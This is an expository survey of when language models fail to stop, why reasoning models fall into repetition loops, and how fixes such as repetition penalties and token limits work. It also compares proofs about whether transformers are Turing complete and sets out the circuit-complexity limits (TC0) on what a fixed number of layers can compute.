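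A model can still be tight if the end token has probability zero at some step, as long as the run can later reach a text where the end token is possible. Du and colleagues prove that a model with finitely many states is tight if and only if, from every state that a run can reach, some sequence of possible picks leads to the end token. One of their examples fails this test. After an a, the model writes another a with probability 0.7, writes a b with probability 0.2, and stops with probability 0.1. After a b, it always writes another b. A run that starts with a stops only if it does so before the first b. This has probability $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3$, so two thirds of these runs never end.

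If we change the model to stop with probability 0.1 after a *b*, it becomes tight. But greedy decoding still never stops, because after an *a* the most probable token is always another *a*. Tightness guarantees that random sampling from the model's own probabilities stops with probability 1, but it doesn't guarantee that other decoding rules stop.

A common rule called top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and gives all the others probability zero. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows how this can trap a model that starts to repeat itself. With a threshold of 0.9, if the token that continues the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only candidate left, and the model cannot pick the end token. If this holds at every position of the loop from then on, the run never ends.

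Researchers tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by feeding each one a passage repeated up to 200 times and measuring the probability that it would repeat the passage again. This probability rose steeply over the first few copies. With truncation, which discards unlikely tokens, set to a threshold of 0.9, the models could not leave the loop during the last ten measured repetitions for between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model. Without truncation, leaving was always possible. Because the researchers supplied the repetitions, these figures measure whether a model can leave a loop, not how often it enters one.

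A model may also be able to leave a loop but be very unlikely to do so. If it continues the loop with probability 0.9999 at each token, it has an 82% chance of continuing for another 2,000 tokens. Chen and Wang gave two models prompts that asked for structured output such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped until the limit in 59 of 360 runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 54. Decoding is greedy at a temperature of zero, and higher temperatures make improbable tokens more likely. Without truncation, the models still looped until the limit in 53 and 40 runs at a temperature of 0.6, and in 24 and 0 runs at a temperature of 1.

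### How often models repeat themselves

Hammouri and colleagues first noticed endless output by accident, while asking nonsensical questions of a system that retrieves documents for a language model. They later ran an automated search for three-token prompts that would make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repeat a chosen pair of tokens. Of the 10,000 prompts it returned, 1,512 produced non-halting output. This 15% rate comes from a deliberate search on a model from 2024, so we can infer little from it about ordinary use. But the result does show that a model trained to finish its answers can still fail to stop on many inputs.

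Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, repeat themselves on ordinary problems in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They tested nine open models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary-school students. They generated 20 responses of up to 30,000 tokens for each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram, a run of 30 units of text, at least 20 times.

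All nine models looped at low temperatures, but looping largely disappeared at higher ones. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. (Distillation trains a "student" model on text that a "teacher" model has written.) OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, but its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest and 13% of those to the 20 easiest.

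Later measurements cover more models and tasks. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems to provoke loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model had the highest looping rate, 62%. Commercial models from 2025 looped less often, with rates of 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both in their reasoning modes. Neither looped on AIME 2025 or on a sample of SuperGPQA, a set of difficult exam questions. Most of the commercial models' loops were repeated digits, which are not always a fault, since some fractions have repeating decimals.

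Twist and colleagues tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of programming tasks, using greedy decoding. On several combinations of model and task set, more than half of the runs used up all 32,000 tokens without finishing their reasoning. A program then checked the text for loops at least 2,000 characters long with at least three complete cycles. It found loops in 94% of the runs that had used up the limit. Among runs that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens but still gave an answer, 99% contained no loop. Such a loop is therefore a much better sign than length alone that a run won't finish.

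None of these experiments shows that a run would have continued forever. If a model's context window is longer than 30,000 tokens, a run cut off at that length has not passed Hammouri and colleagues' test, because the window may still contain text from before the loop.

### Why reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues argue that loops come from errors in learning. A student model that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher.

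They propose two ways such errors could cause loops. The first involves a choice between a step that is hard to learn, such as the next move in a proof, and an easy one, such as restating a known fact. Suppose the training texts make progress with probability 0.7 and go back to the start with probability 0.3. If the student cannot distinguish the right next step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 0.7 evenly over all five, giving each 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time.

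To test this, they trained a small transformer to find its way through a graph in which five paths lead from a central node. The training texts had the probabilities just described. With greedy decoding, the model often moved back and forth between the start and the central node. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random.

The second mechanism can cause loops even without a hard step. In another version of the task, all five paths were equally probable in the training texts, and a walk that reached a wrong end returned to the start and tried again. The trained model slightly preferred some paths, and this preference tended to persist. On 80% of repeat visits to the central node, its most probable choice was the same as on the visit before. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a fixed choice, so the model kept trying the same path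 and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. At higher temperatures, it reached the goal about 99% of the time. Training on walks that favoured untried paths also removed the loops.

Once a model starts looping, repetition makes it more likely to continue. When one training example in a thousand was a walk that only looped, the model behaved normally at first, but after several repetitions its probability of going back rose towards 1. Ordinary training data also contains some repeated text, which may have the same effect on large models.

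Some evidence from real models fits the first mechanism. On an AIME problem about pairs of letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck restating that each word is a sorted pair. When Pipis and colleagues gave the text from just before the loop to QwQ-32B, it continued without looping and made progress. They acknowledge that the graph task leaves out much of what happens in a real reasoning model, where several causes may act together. They also retrained the small models after a reader found a mistake in their handling of padding, which changed some details but not the main conclusions or the results for existing models.

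Raising the temperature reduces looping without correcting what the model has learned. In a version of the first graph task where the training walks included wrong paths, the model took 67 steps on average at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

### Breaking loops and enforcing limits

Another remedy is to lower the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. Chen and Wang show that a penalty with a fixed maximum can fail, because the repeating token's lead in score may be larger than the penalty. They combined an existing penalty called DRY with one that grows exponentially with the number of repetitions. In their structured-output test of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, this eliminated the runs that looped until the limit.

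A model that leaves a loop may still fail to finish. Qwen3-4B completed its reasoning within 3,000 tokens in 62% of runs with the recommended settings and in 66% with the new penalty. Most of the unfinished runs were simply too long. A penalty can even prevent a model from stopping. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a test in which a strong repetition penalty made 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task run to the maximum length, with increasingly broken syntax. Code has to reuse the same symbols, which the penalty discouraged.

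Asking the model to be brief is unreliable too. When Twist and colleagues told the seven models to use no more than 8,000 tokens for reasoning, only one exceeded that limit substantially less often, and it still did so in 22% of runs, down from 36%. Having the software insert the marker that ends the reasoning after a set number of tokens worked better, because it left the rest of the 32,000 tokens for the answer. With a suitable limit, the share of tasks that CodeReason-7B solved rose by almost 20 percentage points. The best limit varied between models, and OpenReason-7B did best on average with no separate reasoning.

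## Are transformers Turing complete?

Published answers conflict. Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, describe the transformer as a fully capable, programmable computer. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing complete. The answers differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about what can grow with the input.

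Halting is decidable for a network that uses greedy decoding and a finite window, so such a network can't be Turing complete without outside memory that can grow. Cui and colleagues distinguish two settings. A fixed system uses the same network, decoding rule and method of choosing what goes into the window for inputs of every length. A scaling family uses a longer window or more precise numbers for longer inputs. They argue that both the usual definition of Turing completeness and a realistic account of deployed models require a fixed system, but that many published proofs are about scaling families.

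The distinction matters because the choice of networks can supply the answers. If we could choose a separate network for each input length without restriction, the network for length $n$ could have the answer to the $n$-th case of the halting problem built in. A proof about a family of networks is therefore more informative if a simple rule produces the network for each length.

### A tape in the digits of a number

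Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine because one unit can store a stack of symbols, and two stacks can represent the machine's tape. One stack holds the squares to the left of the head, with the nearest on top, and the other holds the head's square and everything to its right. To move the head, the network moves the top symbol from one stack to the other.

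Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, explain why the obvious encoding, with the symbols as binary digits, doesn't work. Numbers just above and just below 1/2 have different first digits, but a network's output changes continuously with its input and cannot jump between them. The networks of the 1990s used base 4 instead, with the digit 1 for a zero and the digit 3 for a one. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes

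$$x = \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{3}{64} = \frac{55}{64}.$$

A stack with a zero on top now lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with a one on top lies between 3/4 and 1. Because of the gap, a unit can read the top symbol $b$ by computing $4x - 2$ and clipping the result to the range 0 to 1. To remove the symbol, the network computes $4x - (2b + 1)$. In the example this gives 55/16 − 3 = 7/16, which encodes the remaining stack 0, 1. To add a symbol $b$, it computes $(x + 2b + 1)/4$.

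Each symbol takes two binary digits, so a 16-bit float with 11 significant binary digits can hold about five symbols. A longer tape needs more precision. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) points out that one early proof for transformers also needs more precision for a longer tape, because its transformer imitates such a recurrent network.

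### Reconstructing the tape with attention

Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló published the first proof that transformers are Turing complete in 2019. *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions that short statements of the theorem leave out. The transformer writes intermediate tokens, receives a positional encoding (numbers that indicate where each token stands), and uses average-hard attention. Average-hard attention gives all the weight to the best-matching position, or divides it equally among positions that tie for best. Ordinary attention uses softmax, which in exact arithmetic gives every position some weight.

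The network writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. No token contains the tape, so the network has to compute which symbol is under the head. First it averages all the moves so far, counting a move to the right as 1 and a move to the left as −1. If the moves were right, right, left and right, the average is 1/2, and multiplying by the four steps puts the head two squares to the right of its start. The network then finds the last step at which the machine wrote on that square and copies the symbol written there. If there is none, it copies the symbol from the input.

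The averages become harder to distinguish as the run gets longer. After 10,000 moves, the averages for neighbouring possible head positions differ by 0.0002, but 16-bit floats between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so rounding gives some different positions the same average. The number of bits needed grows with the number of steps, though only logarithmically. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, rounding can break constructions of this kind at short context lengths even with 32-bit numbers.

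### A queue in the context window

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, fix both the number of weights and their precision. Their transformer simulates a Post machine, which has finitely many states and a queue instead of a tape. In the version they use, each step removes the symbol at the front of the queue, and a rule table determines the next state and the symbol to add at the back.

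For example, a Post machine can flip every bit of its input and halt when it reaches a blank, written #. For the input 101 and a queue of length four, it works as follows.

| Queue, front first | Symbol removed | Symbol added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 # | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 # 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 # 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| # 0 1 0 | # | #, then halt |
| 0 1 0 # | | |

In the transformer, the context window is the queue, with the oldest token at the front. Each token is a pair consisting of a symbol and a state. The transformer carries out one step of the Post machine like this:

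1. The positional encoding labels the oldest token in the window 2, the newest 1 and all others 0.
2. Attention picks the token with the largest label and copies its symbol.
3. The feedforward part combines this symbol with the state in the newest token, looks up the rule and outputs a new pair.
4. The software appends the new pair to the text, and the oldest token drops out of the window.

One layer with one attention head is enough. If the input is shorter than the window, no token has the label 2 at first, and the network writes blanks until the window is full.

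A Post machine can imitate a Turing machine by keeping the square under the head at the front of the queue. When the Turing machine writes a symbol and moves right, the Post machine removes the old symbol from the front and adds the new one at the back. A move left takes much longer because the queue turns in only one direction, so nearly all the symbols have to move from the front to the back before the previous square reaches the front. Imitating $t$ steps on a tape of $s$ squares can take on the order of $t \cdot s$ tokens, or roughly a billion for a million steps on a thousand squares.

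In a follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), Li and Wang call such lengths impractical and reduce them by using several queues. Each step then takes about $s^\varepsilon$ tokens, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like given enough attention heads. With $\varepsilon = 1/3$ and a thousand squares, this is about 10 tokens per step instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

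The power of the original construction depends on the length of the window. For yes-or-no problems and any non-decreasing $s(n)$ that is at least the input length $n$, Li and Wang prove that

$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)].$$

The left side contains the problems that a fixed-size transformer can solve with a window proportional to $s(n)$, and the right side contains those that a Turing machine can solve with a number of tape squares proportional to $s(n)$. The queue construction shows that the transformer can do everything the Turing machine can. Conversely, a Turing machine can store the last $s(n)$ tokens on its tape and calculate the transformer's next token, using only extra space proportional to $s(n)$.

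The window therefore has to grow with the memory a computation needs, not with its running time, which can grow much faster. For example, solving the puzzle game Sokoban takes memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle, but computer scientists widely believe that the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial. If the simulated machine is universal, a single set of weights can run any program the user puts in the prompt, provided the window is long enough.

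But one part of the network changes with the length of the window. The label 2 belongs to the token three places before the newest in a window of four tokens, and to the token 999 places before it in a window of 1,000. Li and Wang give an explicit formula for this change and keep all the other parameters fixed.

### Softmax attention and low precision

Hard attention simplifies these proofs, but practical transformers use softmax. Hongjian Jiang, Michael Hahn, Georg Zetzsche and Anthony Lin published a proof for softmax in 2026. Brösamle and Eckstein explain that the transformer in this proof simulates a counter machine, which has finitely many states and a few counters. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or test whether it is zero.

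Counter machines are Turing complete because a large number can encode an entire tape. For example, 11 can represent the binary tape 1011. This encoding is slow, because a tape of 30 binary symbols can correspond to a number above a billion, which the machine has to reach by adding 1 repeatedly. The number of generated tokens can therefore grow exponentially with the number of Turing machine steps. The required precision grows logarithmically with the length of the text, and so linearly with the number of simulated steps. Brösamle and Eckstein still call this the only result they know of in which a softmax transformer with truly fixed parameters is Turing complete.

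Their own construction keeps the precision almost constant and lets the network grow. Before the conversion to softmax, the layers pass only the values −1, 0 and 1 to each other. The network stores a position such as 11 as binary digits in separate coordinates, so no single number has to be very precise. It writes one token per Turing machine step, and at regular intervals it also writes out the head's position in binary. To find the last time the machine wrote on the current square, the network does a binary search of the earlier tokens. This takes about 20 rounds for a million tokens and 30 for a billion, and each round needs its own layers.

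Softmax and rounding introduce small errors. Extra feedforward layers correct them by replacing any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 with that number. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. But a given network still has a maximum context length, because the number of layers and their width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

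In a second version, the model writes a section of text, summarises the machine's state and tape, and continues from the summary alone. The context length then depends on how much tape the machine uses, not on how long it runs, and the network grows only with the logarithm of the tape length.

### A single network for every length

Qiao and colleagues fix the whole network, including its positional encoding, but let it read inputs and write chains of thought of any length. They prove that with fixed precision such a network cannot do arithmetic correctly on all inputs. For example, the expressions 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on all have different values, but beyond a certain length the network gives two of them the same answer.

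The proof depends partly on rotary positional encoding, a common method that uses sines and cosines of the distance between two tokens. When the angles are rounded, the sines and cosines repeat after some number of positions $C$. Attention then cannot distinguish a token at distance $d$ from an identical one at distance $d + C$.

The other part is the sum that softmax uses to turn scores into weights. Qiao and colleagues use a model of arithmetic in which numbers have $q$ decimal places and anything larger than $10^q$ becomes infinite. If $q = 3$, the smallest positive number is 0.001 and the largest finite number is 1,000. Suppose the input contains more than a million copies of a token, all of which attention treats identically. If each copy contributes at least 0.001, the sum exceeds 1,000 and becomes infinite. Dividing by infinity gives zero, so the attention head outputs zero. If each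 contribution rounds to zero, the copies have no effect.

In both cases, adding another $C$ repetitions of "+1" leaves the layer's result unchanged. The same argument works for each later layer, so the network assigns the same scores to the first generated token for both expressions and picks the same token. The same is true of every later token, so the two generated texts are identical and at least one of the answers is wrong.

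The overflow rule is a modelling choice. In real software, a long sum of equal terms may stop growing, because of rounding, before it overflows, and the proof would need changes to cover this. But the underlying difficulty would probably remain, because a fixed number of bits can record only finitely many counts.

Qiao and colleagues also consider infinite precision. In a transformer with $L$ layers, changing one token (other than the last) in a text of $n$ tokens changes the output scores by at most

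$$C_F \frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C_F$ is a constant that depends on the network. For three layers, the fraction falls from about 0.05 at a thousand tokens to 0.0002 at a million. Changing one digit of a long sum changes the correct answer, so at some point the network has to write a different token. If its preferred token must always lead the alternatives by some fixed margin, a small enough change in the scores can't make it switch, and the network fails on sufficiently long sums.

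This may happen only at extreme lengths, because $C_F$ can be enormous. For example, if one token's attention score is 20 points above all the others, that token keeps more than 99% of the weight among a million tokens. The proof also doesn't apply to greedy decoding without a required margin. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether an infinite-precision transformer of their type can be Turing complete without further conditions.

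### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

Li and Wang fix the precision and the number of weights, as do Qiao and colleagues, but the two papers reach opposite conclusions because their other assumptions differ. The most important difference is in the positional encoding. Li and Wang change it for each window length so that attention can always find the oldest token, while Qiao and colleagues use one encoding for all lengths, and it eventually repeats. Li and Wang also use hard attention on a sliding window, which involves no large sum that could overflow, whereas Qiao and colleagues apply softmax to the entire text.

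If Li and Wang's transformer has a window of 1,000 tokens and receives a sum 2,000 tokens long, it needs a longer window and a matching positional encoding. If we count the encoding as part of the network, this is a different network with the same weights, and the construction is a scaling family. The family is harmless in that a short formula produces every member. By contrast, Brösamle and Eckstein note that a 2024 construction by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues writes the circuit it simulates into the positional encoding, which therefore contributes much more to the computation.

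The following table compares the constructions for a Turing machine that runs for $t$ steps and uses $s$ squares of tape. "Grows with" leaves out constant factors.

| Construction | Precision | Context length | Positional encoding | Generated tokens | Outside memory | One network for all input lengths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag (recurrent) | Grows with $s$ | No window | None | None, but the network updates its state repeatedly | None | Yes, with unlimited precision |
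| Pérez and colleagues | Grows with $\log t$ | Grows with $t$ | Same formula at every length | About $t$ | None | Yes, with unlimited precision |
| Li and Wang, single queue | Fixed | Grows with $s$ | Changes with the window | Up to about $t \cdot s$ | None | Same weights, different encoding |
| Jiang and colleagues | Grows with $t$ | Up to exponential in $t$ | Same formula at every length | Up to exponential in $t$ | None | Yes, with unlimited precision |
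| Brösamle and Eckstein | Almost fixed | Grows with $t$ | Binary digits of the position | About $t$ | None | No, size grows with $\log t$ |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | Almost fixed | Grows with $s$ | Binary digits of the position | About $t$ | None | No, size grows with $\log s$ |
| Qiao and colleagues, single transformer | Fixed | Unlimited | Fixed and repeating | Unlimited | None | Yes, but not Turing complete |
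| Qiao and colleagues, agent | Fixed | Grows with the memory | Fixed | A fixed number per call | Unlimited | Yes |

### How much the surrounding program contributes

A deployed model has a fixed window, so longer computations depend on what the software does when the window is full. Cui and colleagues compare several methods, including replacing the contents of the window with a summary, as coding assistants do when they compact a long session. If the summary has a fixed maximum length, the system can remember only a fixed amount, however long the input is. For example, it could not check whether an arbitrarily long string contains equally many a's and b's, because the difference between the two counts can grow too large for the summary to record. The summaries in Brösamle and Eckstein's construction are more powerful because they grow with the tape.

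Another method stores the whole text outside the window and gives the model only the first $N$ tokens. At each step, the software appends the model's next token to the end of the text and deletes the first token, so the text stays as long as the original input. This resembles Li and Wang's queue, except that the queue can now be longer than the window. The system can use memory proportional to the input's length, which is enough for one fixed network to evaluate sums like 1+1+1 of any length. If the model could sometimes add two tokens while the software deleted one, the text could grow without limit, and the queue could hold a tape of any length.

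Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that language models with outside memory are computationally universal. Qiao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for an agent with two transformers, a memory and some simple tools. The memory contains the tape, with the machine's state written next to the head's position. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. The decision transformer checks whether the memory contains the halting state.
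2. If it doesn't, a search tool finds the state and the symbols on either side of it.
3. The execution transformer applies one rule of the Turing machine to this short piece of text.
4. A replacement tool writes the result back into the memory.

The tools are the same for every Turing machine. A single network can also act as both transformers, with a different prompt for each role. In the proof, the decision transformer reads the entire memory, so its context still has to grow. But the short piece of text contains the state, so the designer could have the decision transformer read only that.

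In this agent, the program provides the unlimited memory and finds the right place in it, while the execution transformer only has to reproduce a finite table of rules. Some universal Turing machines have fewer than 30 rules, so the table can be very small. An ordinary lookup table could replace the execution transformer without making the agent less powerful. The Turing completeness of an agent is therefore very weak evidence about the abilities of the model inside it.

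### An experiment with arithmetic

Outside memory can still make a model more reliable on problems that fit easily into its context window. Qiao and colleagues tested this on three models (Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air) with 1,300 arithmetic expressions, 100 for each of 13 lengths between 1 and 30 operators. Each model received every expression under two conditions. In the single-model condition, it saw the whole expression and could reason in text before answering. In the agent condition, it worked through the expression one operation at a time.

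The agent's memory first contained the whole expression, 15/5 + 19/3. The model chose the first division, a tool extracted 15/5, and a separate call to the model returned 3. Another tool replaced 15/5 with 3 in the memory. The agent then handled 19/3 and the addition the same way, ending with 28/3. The tools never did arithmetic, chose an operator or corrected the model.

Over all lengths, GLM4.5-air solved 72.92% of the expressions alone and 83.38% as an agent. On expressions with 30 operators, the agent beat the single model by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, the agent sometimes matched the single model or did worse. For each operation, the agent makes one call to choose the operator and another to calculate the result, and an error in either usually makes the final answer wrong. If each operation succeeded 99% of the time,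 the agent would get about 74% of the 30-operator expressions right.

For GLM4.5-air, mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, made up of 60 mistakes in the order of operations and 66 in calculation. Protocol errors, where the output reached the length limit or had the wrong format, rose from 11 to 90.

The two conditions had different token limits. The single model could generate at most 1,024 tokens per expression, while the agent could generate 512 per call, or 30,720 for an expression with 30 operators and two calls per operator. Reaching the limit can't explain most of GLM4.5-air's errors in the single-model condition, since only 11 were protocol errors. But the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of outside memory from that of dividing the problem into small steps and spending more tokens on it. It also doesn't test the theorem, which concerns expressions of unlimited length. Qiao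 and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

### What weights could do and what training finds

In the Turing-completeness proofs, mathematicians choose the weights by hand. The proofs show that suitable weights exist under the stated conditions, but training may not find them. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that transformers are hard to train on some tasks for finite automata, even though their theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist.

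They also trained small transformers to solve difficult Sudokus by imitating a search program that tries a number, continues, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. A network with 6 layers learned this well if it could write a summary after every 512 tokens. Without summaries, a network of the same size trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens failed on many puzzles whose solutions were much shorter than that. Using 8 layers fixed this, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit values made almost no difference. This result fits their theory, in which the network has to grow with the length of the text, better than it fits the earlier constructions, which need more precision.

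With summaries, a network trained on short solutions could also produce much longer ones. A 12-layer network trained on solutions of at most 4,096 tokens solved 99.96% of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which took between 1 million and 9 million tokens. But the training data included every step of a correct algorithm, and Sudoku needs about the same amount of memory for easy and hard puzzles. Longer solutions therefore required the network to repeat a familiar kind of section more times, without having to handle a larger memory.

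Qiao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training has zero probability of producing a network that is correct on inputs of every length. They assume infinite precision and a training process that produces weights from a continuous probability distribution. They also limit the number of acceptable chains of thought for each input. For arithmetic, there must be fewer than roughly $\sqrt{n}$ for an input of length $n$. As they acknowledge, the result does not carry over to actual computers, because finite precision allows only finitely many settings of the weights, and a suitable one could have a positive probability. Even with infinite precision, a network that fails at some length could be correct on every input that anyone will ever give it.

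## What can a fixed number of layers not compute?

A forward pass always ends, but a stricter limit on what it can compute is that the number of sequential steps does not grow with the input. A longer text adds positions and comparisons between them, but a processor can do that extra work in parallel, and an 80-layer network still has 80 layers. Some problems seem to need a chain of steps that gets longer as the input does. If they do, no choice of weights lets a fixed number of layers solve them at every input length.

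### Circuits and the class TC0

Computer scientists measure sequential work with Boolean circuits. A circuit is an acyclic graph of gates that operate on bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures how long the calculation takes if there is enough hardware to run every available gate at once.

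Each circuit accepts inputs of one length, so solving a problem for all lengths takes a family of circuits. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that circuits suit transformers because both work in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Two classes of problems matter here:

- $\mathsf{AC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed depth and a size that grows at most polynomially, for example like $n^3$. A gate may have any number of inputs.
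- $\mathsf{TC}^0$ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. With some extra constant inputs, a majority gate can check whether at least $k$ of $n$ bits are 1.

Parity, the problem of determining whether a string has an odd number of ones, shows the difference between $\mathsf{AC}^0$ and $\mathsf{TC}^0$. A five-bit string has an odd number of ones if it has at least one but not at least two, at least three but not at least four, or all five. A circuit can check all these thresholds at once and combine the results with NOT, AND and OR gates. This takes four layers of gates whether the string has five bits or five million, so parity is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that it is not in $\mathsf{AC}^0$.

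A family of circuits, like a family of networks, could have the answers to the halting problem built into it. The uniform version of $\mathsf{TC}^0$ rules this out by requiring that a single program print the circuit for any length $n$, using memory proportional to $\log n$. From here on, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ means this version.

### Why a transformer fits into TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that if each number in a transformer has at most $c \log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input and $c$ is a constant, the transformer can only solve problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. This is roughly the precision needed to number the positions in the input, which is 20 bits for a million positions. The proof converts the network into a circuit as follows.

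1. A function of $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit can contain its complete table of values. One AND gate recognises each possible input, and one OR gate per output bit collects the inputs for which that bit is 1. Including the NOT gates, the depth is three.
2. Tables of this kind calculate the attention scores for all pairs of positions at once, again with depth three.
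3. Threshold gates add up $n$ scores in some fixed depth $D$.
4. Another set of tables computes the weighted values, another sum produces the average, and a last table does the work of the feedforward part.

One layer therefore has depth $3 + D + 3 + D + 3 = 9 + 2D$. The initial encoding of tokens and positions adds 3, so a transformer with $L$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2D)L.$$

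For 80 layers this is $723 + 160D$. The formula does not include the input length. Because a table can hold any function, the result covers every setting of the weights and every way of computing attention scores.

More precision probably doesn't help. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond practical levels. Less precision tightens the limit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that transformers with a fixed number of bits per value stay within $\mathsf{AC}^0$, so each of them must fail at parity on inputs beyond some length.

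Li and colleagues also point out that the earlier proofs treat a long sum as if the computer added everything exactly and rounded once at the end, whereas a real processor rounds after each addition. They show that the $\mathsf{TC}^0$ bound still holds with rounding after each addition for numbers with a fixed binary point and logarithmic precision. They leave the question open for floating-point numbers of the same precision.

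### Which problems lie outside

$\mathsf{TC}^0$ is the smallest in a series of classes:

$$\mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{NL} \subseteq \mathsf{P}.$$

$\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with polynomial size and depth proportional to $\log n$. $\mathsf{L}$ contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$. $\mathsf{NL}$ is a variant of $\mathsf{L}$ that includes the problem of deciding whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another. $\mathsf{P}$ contains all the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

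Most researchers believe that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, but nobody has proved this, or even that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{P}$. Claims that a transformer cannot solve systems of linear equations in one pass, or check whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence, therefore depend on a conjecture. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ turned out to equal $\mathsf{P}$, circuits of fixed depth could do both.

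A few impossibility results don't depend on unproven conjectures. Every problem in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ can be solved with logarithmic memory, but some problems solvable with polynomial memory provably need more than that. General planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from one situation to another, is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. So no transformer covered by the theorem can solve all planning problems in a single pass.

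Merrill and Sabharwal note that the limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs, so a network may solve all the short cases of a hard problem. They add that the limits concern exact solutions, although for some problems even approximation is known to be hard. The theorem does not show how often a network will be wrong on the inputs people give it.

They also suggest, more speculatively, that the limit comes from a tradeoff. Transformers are practical to train on huge amounts of text because their calculations run in parallel, but any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits. They mention that the restriction could instead help networks learn by narrowing the choice of functions, but they have no evidence for this.

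### Composing permutations of five objects

Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE, and a list of instructions rearranges them. The first three instructions are to swap the first two cups, move the first cup to the end, and reverse the row. The order changes to BACDE, then ACDEB, then BEDCA. The task is to give the order after $n$ instructions.

This is easy to do step by step. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and there are 120 possible instructions, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every step. A network that has to answer in one pass can't follow the list one instruction at a time, because the list may have more instructions than the network has layers. But it can merge neighbouring pairs of instructions in parallel, so that eight instructions become four, then two, then one, in three rounds. A thousand instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of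 rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but a long enough list still needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can carry out.

Some tasks that look similar have a shortcut. To add a long list of numbers modulo 7, a network can count how often each number occurs, because their order makes no difference. Order does matter when composing permutations, but permutations of four objects still have a shortcut because of their group's special structure. David Barrington proved in 1986 that $\mathsf{AC}^0$ circuits can translate every problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$ into a list of permutations of five objects to compose. A general shortcut for five objects would therefore put all of $\mathsf{NC}^1$ into $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If the two classes differ, as most researchers believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can compose arbitrarily long lists of these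 permutations in one pass.

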